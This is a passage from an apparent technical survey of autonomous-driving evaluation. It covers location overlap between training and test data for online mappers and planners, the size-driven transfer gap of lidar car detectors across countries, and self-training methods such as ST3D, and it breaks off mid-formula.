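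*StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu et al., 2023) argued that overlap might not be a problem for object detection, because the objects on a street change between drives while the map stays almost the same. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh et al., 2026) still uses the original nuScenes split for detection for this reason. However, overlap may affect detection too. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) trained SparseDrive on both kinds of split and reported a detection mAP of 41.8 on the original split and 32.8 on the disjoint one. The two splits have different test scenes, so harder scenes in the disjoint split could explain some of the difference.

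### Mapping accuracy on new streets and in new cities

Yuan and colleagues found that more than 84% of nuScenes validation locations and 54% of Argoverse 2 validation locations also appear in the training data. They used Roddick and Cipolla's geographic split for nuScenes and created a new one for Argoverse 2. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* criticizes this nuScenes split for dividing the data into large, visually similar neighbourhoods, which limits the variety within each set, and the Argoverse 2 split for having no separate test set. Its near-extrapolation split divides the cities more finely, so that every set includes residential, commercial and industrial areas. Under this split, about 1% of nuScenes validation and test samples, and none in Argoverse 2, are within 5 m of a training sample.

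The usual score for mappers that output lines is again mAP, but a predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance from the true line is below a threshold. Chamfer distance is the average distance from points on each line to the nearest point on the other. The score is an average over thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m and over three classes: lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. The table gives the results for two camera-only mappers. The last column is an average over several ways of choosing the held-out areas.

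| Mapper | Dataset | Known streets | New streets, same cities | Held-out areas or cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| StreamMapNet | nuScenes | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 |
| MapTRv2 | Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet | Argoverse 2 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

A smaller training set can't explain the drop from known to new streets, because the original and near-extrapolation training sets are about the same size. On nuScenes, this drop is far larger than the further drop for new cities in the last column. On Argoverse 2, the two are similar, at 8 to 10 points for new streets and a further 6 to 10 for new cities. Each column uses different test scenes, so these differences are only rough estimates of the effects of new streets and new cities.

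The last column also means different things for the two datasets. The Argoverse 2 tests hold out whole cities: Pittsburgh, Miami, or the other four together. One nuScenes test trains on Boston and Singapore's One-North district and holds out Queenstown and Holland Village, also in Singapore. The other swaps the Singapore districts. Boston and part of Singapore are always in the training data, so neither nuScenes test holds out a whole city. The Argoverse 2 results are therefore better evidence of how much a mapper's performance drops in a new city.

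An experiment with extra frames supports the idea that the networks memorize places. nuScenes labels two frames per second, but the stored map can supply labels for the frames in between. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives raised its validation score by 24.9 points on the original split, where validation streets overlap with training streets, and by at most 0.7 points on the disjoint split.

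Another check compares a single trained model's scores inside and outside its training area. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) presents a mapper that combines aerial images with the car's own sensors. After training on the original nuScenes split, it scored 90.1 mAP on validation samples inside the training area and 39.3 on the samples outside it, for a map of 100 × 50 m around the car. Only 202 samples were outside. For the standard 60 × 30 m map, it scored 54.0 outside the training area, almost the same as the 54.7 it reached with a disjoint split.

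Poor results on new streets don't always come from missing memories, because new streets may also have unfamiliar shapes. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, separate these causes. For each validation sample, they calculate the distance to the nearest training sample and how much its map differs from the most similar training map. On nuScenes the two values have a correlation of 0.72, so a simple comparison of near and far samples mixes memory with shape. They therefore select near and far samples whose maps are about equally unusual, and calculate

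localization overfitting = (M_far − M_near) ÷ M_near

where M is the median distance between predicted and true lines. If M is 0.8 m for near samples and 1.2 m for far ones, the score is 0.5. To measure the effect of shape, they take only the far samples and calculate how quickly the error grows as the maps become less familiar. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. More varied road shapes in the training data can reduce the second problem, and Hubbertz and colleagues report better performance from training sets chosen for such variety.

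Overlap also affects which designs look best. In the original MapTRv2 results on nuScenes, training the network to estimate depth as well raised the score from 56.6 to 59.8. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, the same addition brought no significant gain on the disjoint nuScenes split and left the score at 48.8 on the disjoint Argoverse 2 split. The original MapTR study found GKT the best method for converting image features into a view from above, but on new nuScenes streets GKT came last of three methods, all within 2 points of each other. The overall ranking of the mappers changed little.

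Newer mappers show larger changes. MapTracker, which follows map elements over time, has a published score of 76.1 on the original nuScenes split, compared with 61.5 for MapTRv2. When Zheng and colleagues retrained both on the near-extrapolation split, they scored 27.5 and 26.7. MapTracker's lead was therefore only 0.8 points on new streets, down from 14.6, though different training schedules may account for some of the original lead. MapLightning scored 77.7 on the original split and 35.3 on the disjoint one.

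Disjoint splits aren't interchangeable either. MapTracker's published score on the nuScenes split that Yuan and colleagues used is 40.3, almost 13 points higher than its near-extrapolation score. The remaining overlap is 2.1% in one split and 0.9% in the other. That difference is too small to explain the gap in scores, so the choice of streets probably matters more. Researchers still publish scores on the original split to compare their models with older ones. In November 2026, *ReSMap* reported 84.9 mAP on the original split alongside results on a disjoint one.

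### Planners on familiar streets

A planner's score depends only on the path it proposes, so memorizing the map might not affect it. Poh and colleagues tested this on the first version of NAVSIM, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. Removing these scenes would have left too few for a test, so they divided all four cities into new training, validation and test areas, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. Each set still includes every city, so planners are tested on new streets in cities they were trained on.

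Four planners were trained on each split. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. The fourth, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's motion and past path, so it can't recognize a place.

On each split's own test set, LTF scored only 0.3 PDMS points lower with the new split than with the original, and Ego-MLP scored 2.3 points higher, which suggests that the new test set was easier. Comparing scores across the two test sets would therefore have been misleading, so Poh and colleagues scored both versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither version had trained on. The version trained on the original split had often trained on other drives through the same places, but the version trained on the disjoint split had not.

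They also divided these scenes by whether a training drive in the original split had passed within 5 m in roughly the same direction. This was true of 6,769 scenes and not of the other 1,172. In the table, a positive loss means the version trained on the disjoint split scored lower.

| Planner | Original split | Disjoint split | Loss | Loss at visited places | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
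| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP can't recognize places, so its loss gives an idea of how much the change of training data matters to a planner without that ability. The other planners lost more, almost entirely at places that the original training drives had visited. If the original training set were simply better, its advantage should have appeared at other places too. LTF's negative value comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and without them it is close to zero. For DiffusionDrive, training on other drives through a place helped about as much as training on the test scene itself.

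Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times per split, and every pairing of runs showed a loss, so the result for these two models doesn't depend on a lucky training run. They trained DrivoR and Ego-MLP only once per split. The additional loss at visited places was clear in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, except for DrivoR in Boston. Las Vegas had too few unvisited places for a useful comparison.

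Most of the drop in score came from scenes that scored zero. Their share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. Leaving the road by more than half a metre accounted for almost half of DiffusionDrive's drop, but about half of DrivoR's came from smaller departures. These smaller departures affect PDMS disproportionately because any departure from the drivable area sets the score to zero. On one narrow Pittsburgh street, the planners trained on the disjoint split steered a few decimetres further left than the others, and their score fell from 0.98 to 0.

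DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of their surroundings, which shows more directly what they have memorized. About 65% of the mapped area was outside the camera images or hidden behind something. DiffusionDrive trained on the original split had a road IoU of 0.66 in the visible area and 0.65 in the rest. The version trained on the disjoint split had 0.54 and 0.48. Some hidden road is easy to guess because roads usually continue, but both versions could make that guess. The planners use only the current frame, so earlier frames of the test drive can't have supplied the missing details.

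The planners apparently memorize location-specific information just by training to produce good paths, even without map labels. When Poh and colleagues removed the map task and retrained DiffusionDrive and LTF once per split, DiffusionDrive lost 5.5 points instead of 5.6, and LTF lost 5.8 instead of 3.5. DrivoR, which never had a map task, also lost accuracy.

### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

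Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had concluded in *Driving on Memory* that location memorization was unlikely to be the main reason for high planning scores. Their original question was how much of a NAVSIM score a planner can earn without seeing the current traffic.

MemoryDrivoR is a version of DrivoR that receives no current images. A memory bank stores the features that DrivoR's image encoder produced on training drives, along with the car's position and heading. During a test, the system retrieves up to ten memories from within 20 m of the car, each from a different drive, compresses them, and passes them to the planner in place of camera features. These memories describe the road and how busy it tends to be, but not where other cars are now.

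MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 for a version with neither images nor memories. Replacing the memories with a stored HD map gave 86.6. Löwens and colleagues attribute MemoryDrivoR's high score partly to the test's four-second length and partly to the car's initial motion, which often shows that the human driver has already started to brake. MemoryDrivoR also drove more cautiously where dense traffic was likely. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator with longer routes and more interaction, it scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 for DrivoR with cameras.

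These results show that information about a place is almost enough for a high NAVSIM score, but they don't show whether an ordinary planner reads the road layout from the current images or has memorized it in training. To test this, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, retrained DrivoR with cameras and tested it only on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's second version. The extended score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two towns from the Bench2Drive training data, and the driving score in those towns barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. Both scores should have fallen substantially if they came mainly from memorized locations.

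Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive, LTF and Ego-MLP, but scored the planners on recorded scenes from NAVSIM's first version. Without Pittsburgh in training, DiffusionDrive's score in Pittsburgh fell from 85.8 to 75.0, LTF's fell from 79.4 to 68.8, and Ego-MLP's fell by 3.3 points. No planner lost a full point in the other cities. On the recorded Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIM's second version, DiffusionDrive lost 19 points on the extended score and LTF lost 16.

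The experiments scored planners on different scenes. NAVSIM's second version first tests a planner on a recorded scene and then on artificial images rendered from positions near the recorded path. Löwens and colleagues reported a combined score for both stages, while Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. A planner may recognize a place less reliably in images rendered from slightly different positions. Rendering might also make the task so much harder that it hides a gain of a few points from remembering the route.

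The planners differ too. Poh and colleagues didn't include DrivoR in the Pittsburgh experiment, so no one has compared the same planner under both conditions. DrivoR lost 3.4 points in their test on new streets, so its design probably doesn't prevent memorization. The training data may also have differed, since Löwens and colleagues say about 80% remained after they removed Pittsburgh, whereas Poh and colleagues kept 91%.

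The 3.7-point gain from removing relevant data could also be due to chance. Löwens and colleagues give only one score for each training set, and a result this surprising warrants repeated runs. In the experiment by Poh and colleagues, LTF's Pittsburgh loss ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points depending on which training runs they compared.

Removing a whole city from training takes away both what the planner memorized about the test streets and its experience of that city's typical roads and traffic, so the 11-point losses can't all be attributed to memorization. The test on new streets helps separate the two effects because it kept Pittsburgh in the training data. At visited places in Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive still lost 16.1 points and LTF 7.7, compared with 2.7 and −1.0 elsewhere in the city. The scenes differ from those in the Pittsburgh experiment, but losses this large suggest that memorization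 of particular streets matters a great deal there.

A decisive experiment would be to train DrivoR and LTF several times, with and without Pittsburgh, and score recorded and rendered scenes separately. If removing Pittsburgh lowered both planners' accuracy only on recorded scenes, memorization would depend on familiar viewpoints. If it lowered only LTF's accuracy, the cause would be a difference between the planners. A third training set that included Pittsburgh but left out the test streets would separate memory of those streets from experience of the city.

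For recorded scenes, the evidence from Poh and colleagues is stronger, because they compared planners on identical scenes and found the loss where memorization would cause it. Their results are compatible with the main conclusion of Löwens and colleagues. DrivoR still scores 89.7 on new streets, so most of its score doesn't come from memorized locations. The few points that do are enough to distort comparisons between planners. DrivoR led DiffusionDrive by 5.7 points on the original split and by 8.3 on the disjoint split.

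### Different datasets from the same cities

A different test dataset may also cover the same cities as the training data. In *SV-WAM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a planner on NAVSIM and tested it on nuScenes without further training. They call this zero-shot transfer and report an average L2 error of 0.89 m and a collision rate of 0.16%. But NAVSIM's training data included both nuScenes cities, Boston and Singapore, so the results measure transfer to a different dataset and give little evidence of how the planner would perform in an unfamiliar city.

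Some of the streets are probably the same as well. The nuScenes recordings come from Boston's Seaport and from One-North, Queenstown and Holland Village in Singapore. nuPlan, the source of NAVSIM's data, labels its Singapore map "sg-one-north". A shared district name doesn't show how many test scenes lie on training routes. To find out, researchers would have to convert both datasets to the same coordinates and count the nuScenes test samples within a few metres of a NAVSIM training sample. A simpler way to test transfer to new cities would be to train only on NAVSIM's Las Vegas and Pittsburgh recordings and test on nuScenes.

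## Why lidar detectors misjudge cars in a new country

Testing a lidar detector on a different dataset usually changes the city, the sensors and the labelling rules at once, and accuracy falls sharply. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to detectors misjudging the size of cars in a new country. Later work supports this finding for moves between Germany and the United States. However, these sizes are measured from labelled boxes, which depend on the annotators as well as the cars.

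### Five datasets, each tested against the others

Wang and colleagues used two detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR. PointRCNN works on individual lidar points, proposing a box around each likely object and then refining it. PIXOR first sorts the points into a grid of cells, and the researchers scored it only in bird's-eye view. They trained each detector separately on KITTI, Argoverse, nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo, after converting all the data to KITTI's format and keeping only objects that the front camera could see.

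Wang and colleagues scored only cars, at KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7. KITTI sorts cars into easy, moderate and hard cases partly by their height in pixels, which depends on the camera, so they replaced height with distance. Their easy cases are cars in full view within 30 m. The table gives PointRCNN's 3D AP for these cars.

| Trained on | KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
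| KITTI | 82.5 | 27.7 | 13.3 | 51.8 | 11.9 |
| Argoverse | 33.9 | 57.8 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| nuScenes | 13.4 | 21.8 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 36.7 |
| Lyft | 39.4 | 45.8 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Waymo | 13.1 | 42.6 | 21.6 | 74.5 | 85.3 |

On Waymo, the KITTI-trained detector scores 11.9 and the Waymo-trained one 85.3, a gap of 73.4 points. On KITTI, the Waymo-trained detector scores 69.4 points below the KITTI-trained one. The KITTI-trained detector was trained on only 3,712 scans, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 for each of the other datasets, which may have weakened it. But that can't explain why the Waymo-trained detector does so badly on KITTI. PIXOR also transfers poorly, scoring 28.3 in bird's-eye view on Waymo after training on KITTI and 87.2 after training on Waymo.

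The nuScenes-trained detector has a transfer gap of 48.6 points on Waymo, even though its score falls only from 38.1 on nuScenes to 36.7 on Waymo. Wang and colleagues infer from results like this that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. The small drop understates the transfer problem, though, because Waymo's denser scans make its cars easier to detect.

### Cars found but badly boxed

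A detector can miss a car, or find it but return a box that fits too poorly to count. To tell these failures apart, Wang and colleagues tested detectors on KITTI and lowered the IoU threshold. The scores rose immediately and levelled off below about 0.4, where the detectors trained on the other four datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Those detectors had therefore found the cars but drawn poor boxes around them.

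A predicted box can have the wrong position, heading or size. To test the effect of size alone, Wang and colleagues took every detection that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2 and gave it that car's true dimensions. They left the heading and the centre of the box's base unchanged. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 77.1 and the Waymo-trained detector's score on KITTI from 13.1 to 78.2.

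Modest errors in each dimension multiply. Suppose a car is 4.2 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and a detector centres a box of 5.3 × 2.0 × 1.9 m on it. The car lies entirely inside the box, so the IoU is the smaller size divided by the larger:

IoU from above = (4.2 × 1.8) ÷ (5.3 × 2.0) = 7.56 ÷ 10.60 = 0.71

IoU in 3D = (7.56 × 1.5) ÷ (10.60 × 1.9) = 11.34 ÷ 20.14 = 0.56

The same detection passes the 0.7 threshold in bird's-eye view and fails it in 3D. This helps explain why the KITTI-trained detector scores 45.2 on Waymo in bird's-eye view but only 11.9 in 3D.

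Lidar can't measure a whole car because the laser reaches only the sides that face it. The detector has to estimate where the far side ends, based on the cars in its training data. When Wang and colleagues ran the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, most of its boxes were close to Waymo sizes although the cars were smaller. The average labelled car is 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 m in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 m in Waymo. Even when one of these average boxes sits entirely inside the other, their IoU is only 0.53.

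The experiment with true sizes somewhat overstates the effect of changing countries, because detectors also misjudge sizes on the dataset they were trained on. For example, true sizes raise the Argoverse-trained detector's score on Argoverse from 57.8 to 77.3. A fairer comparison gives true sizes to both the source-only and the target-trained detector. The KITTI-trained detector's transfer gap then shrinks from 73 to 9 points on Waymo, from 36 to 13 on Lyft, from 30 to 12 on Argoverse and from 25 to 13 on nuScenes. By this measure, size errors account for nearly all of the gap on Waymo but only about half of it on nuScenes.

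### Three corrections

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies that don't require the true size of every car, which nobody knows in practice. Output transformation adds the difference between the two datasets' average car sizes to every predicted box. Statistical normalization applies that difference to the source data instead. It resizes each labelled car's box, scales the lidar points inside to fit, and then fine-tunes the detector on the altered scans. Few-shot fine-tuning trains the detector further on 10 labelled scenes from the target dataset, and its scores are averages over five rounds.

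The table shows 3D AP on easy cars for PointRCNN trained on KITTI. The sales figures column shows results for a second version of statistical normalization, which takes the size difference from national car sales.

| Target | Source-only | Output transformation | Statistical normalization | Normalization from sales figures | 10 labelled scenes | Target-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
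| nuScenes | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 23.5 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

Output transformation raises the score on Waymo only to 16.2 and lowers it on the other three datasets. It over-corrects because the detector already enlarges its boxes partway for larger cars, which return lidar points over a larger area. Adding the full size difference then makes the boxes too big.

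The effect is clearest in the opposite direction, from Lyft to KITTI, where output transformation cuts the score from 39.4 to 4.7. Lyft's average car is 0.84 m longer, 0.29 m wider and 0.18 m higher than KITTI's. If the Lyft-trained detector has already corrected for three quarters of this difference, it predicts a box of 4.10 × 1.69 × 1.58 m for an average KITTI car, with an IoU of 0.88. Output transformation then subtracts the full difference, which shrinks the box to 3.26 × 1.40 × 1.40 m and lowers the IoU to 0.66, turning a good detection into an error.

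On Waymo, output transformation brings the bird's-eye score to 86.1, close to the 90.1 of the detector trained on Waymo. The boxes' outlines seen from above are therefore about right. Most of the remaining errors must be in height, since giving the same boxes their true dimensions raised the 3D score to 77.1.

Statistical normalization resizes the points and boxes of cars in the training data together, so the detector can learn how cars of the new size look in a scan instead of relying on a fixed correction. The resulting detector scores 53.3 on Waymo, which closes 56% of the transfer gap without any target labels. Fine-tuning on 10 labelled scenes closes 80%. Detectors trained on Lyft or Waymo and then fine-tuned on 20 labelled KITTI scenes matched a detector trained from scratch on 500.

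Unlike an average car size, labelled scenes also contain information about the new sensor and labelling rules. That probably explains why few-shot fine-tuning scores 18 points higher on Waymo. On Argoverse and nuScenes the two methods are within about 2 points, so a company that knows the right average size would gain little there from labelling 10 scenes.

### Real cars and labelled boxes

Wang and colleagues took average car sizes from four years of sales: 4.40 × 1.79 × 1.49 m in Germany and 5.15 × 1.93 × 1.75 m in the United States. By these figures, American cars are 0.14 m wider, but Waymo's boxes are 0.49 m wider than KITTI's. Normalization based on the sales figures performs worst on Waymo, where the size correction matters most. It reaches 22.8 there, less than half the score with the datasets' own averages.

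Labelling rules probably account for part of the extra width. *MonoCInIS* (2021) describes KITTI's boxes as very tight and those of nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft as wider. Waymo's vehicle class includes trucks and buses, which raises its averages further. Some of the difference may be in the cars themselves, since KITTI dates from 2011 and its cars are older than those in the sales figures.

Width matters because the IoU threshold allows little error in it. A box with KITTI's average width on a car with Waymo's average width has an IoU of 0.77, even if everything else is perfect. If one dataset's annotators drew wider boxes, a detector could therefore lose most of its margin for a reason unrelated to the country.

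Average car sizes differ enough between countries to cause detection failures. A box of the average German size, centred on a car of the average American size, has an IoU of 0.79 from above and 0.67 in 3D. The difference in real car sizes alone would put a typical detection just below the 3D threshold, and differences in labelling lower the IoU further.

Labelling rules can also cause correct detections to be counted as errors. *ST3D* (2021) points out that the Lyft dataset leaves many roadside cars unlabelled, so a detector that finds them loses precision. Wang and colleagues note that Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some as trucks. *ParisLuco3D* (2023) notes that Waymo's pedestrian boxes leave out large objects the pedestrians are carrying.

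### The effect of the lidar

Wang and colleagues had evidence that the sensors differed as well. A classifier could identify almost perfectly which dataset a car's points came from, whereas box dimensions mainly separated KITTI from the rest. They still considered size the main cause of poor transfer, because correcting it restored much of the score. That argument is reasonable for KITTI and Waymo, which both have a 64-beam lidar on the roof, but weaker for nuScenes, which has 32 beams. *MDT3D* (2023) counted an average of 530 lidar points per car in Waymo, 253 in KITTI and 108 in nuScenes.

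Sparse scans can also make a detector's boxes fit poorly, so a poor fit alone doesn't show that the detector learned the wrong car size. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) tested the detectors CenterPoint and SECOND with several roadside lidars. It measured sensor density by effective beam count, which depends on the beams' layout as well as their number. For cars within 20 m, average IoU was higher at the highest effective count than at the lowest, by 11 percentage points for CenterPoint and 18 for SECOND. An 80-beam lidar did about as well as a 128-beam one because their downward beams were arranged almost identically.

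*An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the sensor's effect by removing beams from KITTI scans, which kept the streets, cars and labels the same. The study trained PV-RCNN, a detector that combines individual points with grid cells, on all 64 beams. Tested on 32 beams, it had a car AP of 77.6, compared with 81.5 for a version trained on 32 beams. With 16 beams, the scores were 54.1 and 72.7. Deleting beams at random during training raised the 16-beam score to 71.6, so a gap caused by beam count alone has a simple remedy.

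*Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (Richter, Faion and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller gap between two real lidars on the same car. The car recorded with a high-resolution and a low-resolution lidar simultaneously in 33 cities across six European countries. A PIXOR-based detector trained on the high-resolution scans had 25% higher AP on those scans than on the low-resolution ones. Most of that difference arose because the low-resolution scans contain less information. On those scans, a detector trained on low-resolution data scored only 6% higher than the one trained on high-resolution data, which led by 7% on the high-resolution scans. By comparison, PointRCNN trained on KITTI scored 86% lower on Waymo than PointRCNN trained on Waymo, though this comparison is rough because PointRCNN differs from the PIXOR-based detector.

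### Newer detectors and other road users

Eskandar and colleagues also tested whether the size problem persists in other designs. SECOND predicts adjustments to anchors, which are template boxes of a fixed size. They trained it on Waymo and changed only the anchor size during testing, choosing the size that scored best on labelled target data. Its car AP on KITTI rose from 16.4 to 66.8. On nuScenes, where average car sizes are close to Waymo's, the same procedure raised it only from 18.7 to 21.3. Randomly resizing cars during training, a technique from *ST3D*, helped on KITTI but lowered the score on nuScenes to 14.1.

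These results support car size as the main problem between Waymo and KITTI and suggest that the sensor matters more between Waymo and nuScenes. The scores after anchor tuning are optimistic because the tuning used target labels. Unexpectedly, the best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target cars were larger, so anchor tuning must correct something besides the difference in average size.

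Removing anchors doesn't solve the problem. CenterPoint, which locates object centres without template boxes, scored only 13.9 on KITTI after training on Waymo. More recent papers still report poor transfer. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes detectors' dependence on their training data to differences in beam count and vertical field of view. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that different sensor layouts create domain gaps even between vehicles in the same region. For Waymo to nuScenes, *DALI* (2024) reports an average 3D AP of only about 20 even after adaptation, and attributes this to the sparse and less accurate nuScenes scans.

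Tsai, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *MS3D++*, found that denser input can recover much of the accuracy lost between nuScenes and Waymo. They trained one version of an improved PV-RCNN on single nuScenes scans and another on 10 successive scans combined. The second version's vehicle AP on Waymo was about 36, which was 21 points higher than the first's. Detectors trained on the denser Waymo and Lyft scans gained at most 3.3 points from the same change when tested on other datasets.

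Pedestrians are a useful comparison because their size varies little between countries. Wang and colleagues found average heights of 1.75 to 1.84 m across five datasets, so they expected little benefit from correcting for pedestrian size. Eskandar and colleagues trained the SECOND detector on several classes from Waymo. On KITTI, it scored 41.4 for pedestrians but 9.9 for cars, partly because the IoU threshold for pedestrians is looser, usually 0.5. On nuScenes, its pedestrian score was only 4.4. The average pedestrian there has 12 lidar points, compared with 91 in Waymo, so a size correction could hardly help.

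### Changing only the place

Sun and colleagues split Waymo's data into San Francisco and a suburban part (Phoenix and Mountain View), which kept the sensors and labelling rules constant. They trained PointPillars, a fast grid-based detector, on each part and scored it with APH, a version of AP that gives less credit for boxes with the wrong heading.

| Class | Tested in | Trained in the same part | Trained in the other part | Transfer gap |
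|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Suburban | 44.0 | 36.7 | 7.3 |
| Vehicles | San Francisco | 49.2 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| Pedestrians | Suburban | 20.6 | 19.9 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians | San Francisco | 47.6 | 29.7 | 17.9 |

The vehicle gaps are about a tenth of the gap between KITTI and Waymo, although the two comparisons use different detectors and scores. Even some of this loss may come from familiar streets, because the experiment used the validation set, which may share streets with the training data. Waymo chose only its test set from a separate area. The large pedestrian gap in San Francisco is probably due to the amount of training data, because the suburban part had 210,000 labelled pedestrians and San Francisco had 2 million.

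Both halves of this comparison come from the United States, so it can't show how much a foreign vehicle fleet would add to the gap. Measuring that would require recording with the same vehicle in both countries and having one team label the results. The drives by Richter and colleagues are close to this design, and dividing them by country would show whether car size still matters when the lidars are the same. European fleets probably differ less from one another than German and American fleets do, so a small gap within Europe wouldn't rule out a larger one between Germany and the United States.

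## Adapting lidar detectors with their own predictions as labels

Correcting for car size requires only the average car size in the new place, but a company that has driven there with a lidar also has thousands of unlabelled scans. In self-training, a detector trained on the source data labels these scans and then trains on its own labels. This recovers most of the lost accuracy when the detector already finds the cars and only draws poor boxes around them, but little when the new scans are so sparse that it misses the cars.

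### The training loop and the errors it keeps

Self-training repeats a few steps:

1. Train a detector on labelled source scans.
2. Run it on unlabelled target scans.
3. Keep the boxes that pass a quality test, such as a confidence threshold, as pseudo-labels.
4. Train the detector further on the target scans with these pseudo-labels.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated detector, and stop after a set number of rounds.

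The loop can remove random errors because they partly cancel out in training. Suppose every car in the target city is 4.0 m long and the detector gives five of them lengths of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 m. Training on all five pulls its predictions towards the average, which is correct. A detector trained in a country with larger cars might instead return 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5.0 m. The average is then 4.8 m, which is 20% too long, and training on these labels does not correct the error.

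A confidence threshold doesn't solve this, because confidence usually reflects how likely the object is to be a car, not how well the box fits. If confidence is unrelated to length, the boxes that pass are still 20% too long on average, and training on them reinforces that error. The error can even grow if longer boxes get higher confidence because they look more like source cars. If the threshold then keeps only the three longest, the pseudo-labels average 4.9 m, and the next round starts with an error of 22.5%.

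*ST3D* tested this problem by moving SECOND-IoU, a version of the SECOND detector, from Waymo to KITTI, where cars are smaller. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the 3D AP for cars was 27.5 for the source-only detector and 73.5 for the target-trained one. The ST3D method without its size correction reached only 34.8, despite several filters for bad pseudo-labels. At a threshold of 0.5, however, it scored 92.5 and the target-trained detector 92.3, so the self-trained detector was finding the cars but still giving them the wrong size.

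### The parts of ST3D

ST3D addresses differences in car size before self-training begins. Random object scaling resizes each labelled source car and the lidar points inside its box, with separate random factors for length, width and height. Unlike statistical normalization, it doesn't need the average car size in the target data. However, the factors range from 0.75 to 1.1, which suits a move to smaller cars, such as from Waymo to KITTI, where the average car is 0.81 times as long, 0.77 times as wide and 0.85 times as tall. Scaling alone raised the score on KITTI from 27.5 to 54.7. Self-training on target scans then raised it to 61.8, so about four fifths of the total gain came from changing the source data.

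To choose pseudo-labels, ST3D adds a small output to the network that predicts each box's IoU with the true box. Its training loss is

L = −û log u − (1 − û) log(1 − u)

where u is the predicted IoU and û the actual one. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. A car seen only from behind might get a class confidence of 0.95 but a predicted IoU of 0.5, because its length is uncertain. During self-training, however, û is the overlap with a pseudo-label. If all the pseudo-labels are too long, an equally long prediction gets a high score, so this output can't reveal a shared size error.

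ST3D then sorts the boxes into three groups by predicted IoU. A box that scores at least 0.6 becomes a pseudo-label. ST3D discards a box that scores below 0.25 and treats the area as background. If the score falls in between, ST3D ignores the area in training, so that a doubtful object counts neither as a car nor as background. The object can still become a pseudo-label later if its score improves.

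ST3D stores the pseudo-labels for each scan in a memory bank and updates them every two epochs (passes through the training data). When an old and a new box overlap, it keeps the one with the higher score rather than averaging them, because the average of two boxes with very different headings may fit neither. It adds new boxes that have no match. It keeps an old box after one update without a match, treats it as an ignored area after two and removes it after three, so a single missed detection doesn't delete a good label.

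Most pseudo-labels come from easy objects, since the detector was already confident about them. ST3D therefore makes the training scans gradually harder by rotating and resizing both the whole scene and individual objects. Training has six stages, and the range of these changes grows by a factor of 1.2 from each stage to the next, ending at about 2.5 times the original. Using strong changes from the start gave slightly worse results.

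The table shows how these parts add up on Waymo to KITTI. The initial training used statistical normalization instead of random scaling.

| Method | 3D AP for cars |
|---|---|
| Statistical normalization only | 59.2 |
| Plain self-training added | 65.9 |
| Three groups of boxes added | 67.4 |
| Predicted IoU added | 70.6 |
| Memory bank added | 72.5 |
| Gradually harder scans added | 73.4 |

When the procedure starts with a better estimate of car size, it gains 14.2 points, about twice as much as it does after random scaling. Plain self-training accounts for 6.7 of those points, and the other parts together add 7.5.

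### Additions in ST3D++

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *ST3D++*, extended the method to pedestrians and cyclists. Predicted IoU is a poor guide for pedestrians, which detectors easily confuse with poles and trees. Among pedestrian boxes with a predicted IoU between 0.7 and 0.8, 67% were correct, compared with 90% of those with a class confidence in the same range. ST3D++ therefore combines the two:

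o = φp + (1 − φ)u

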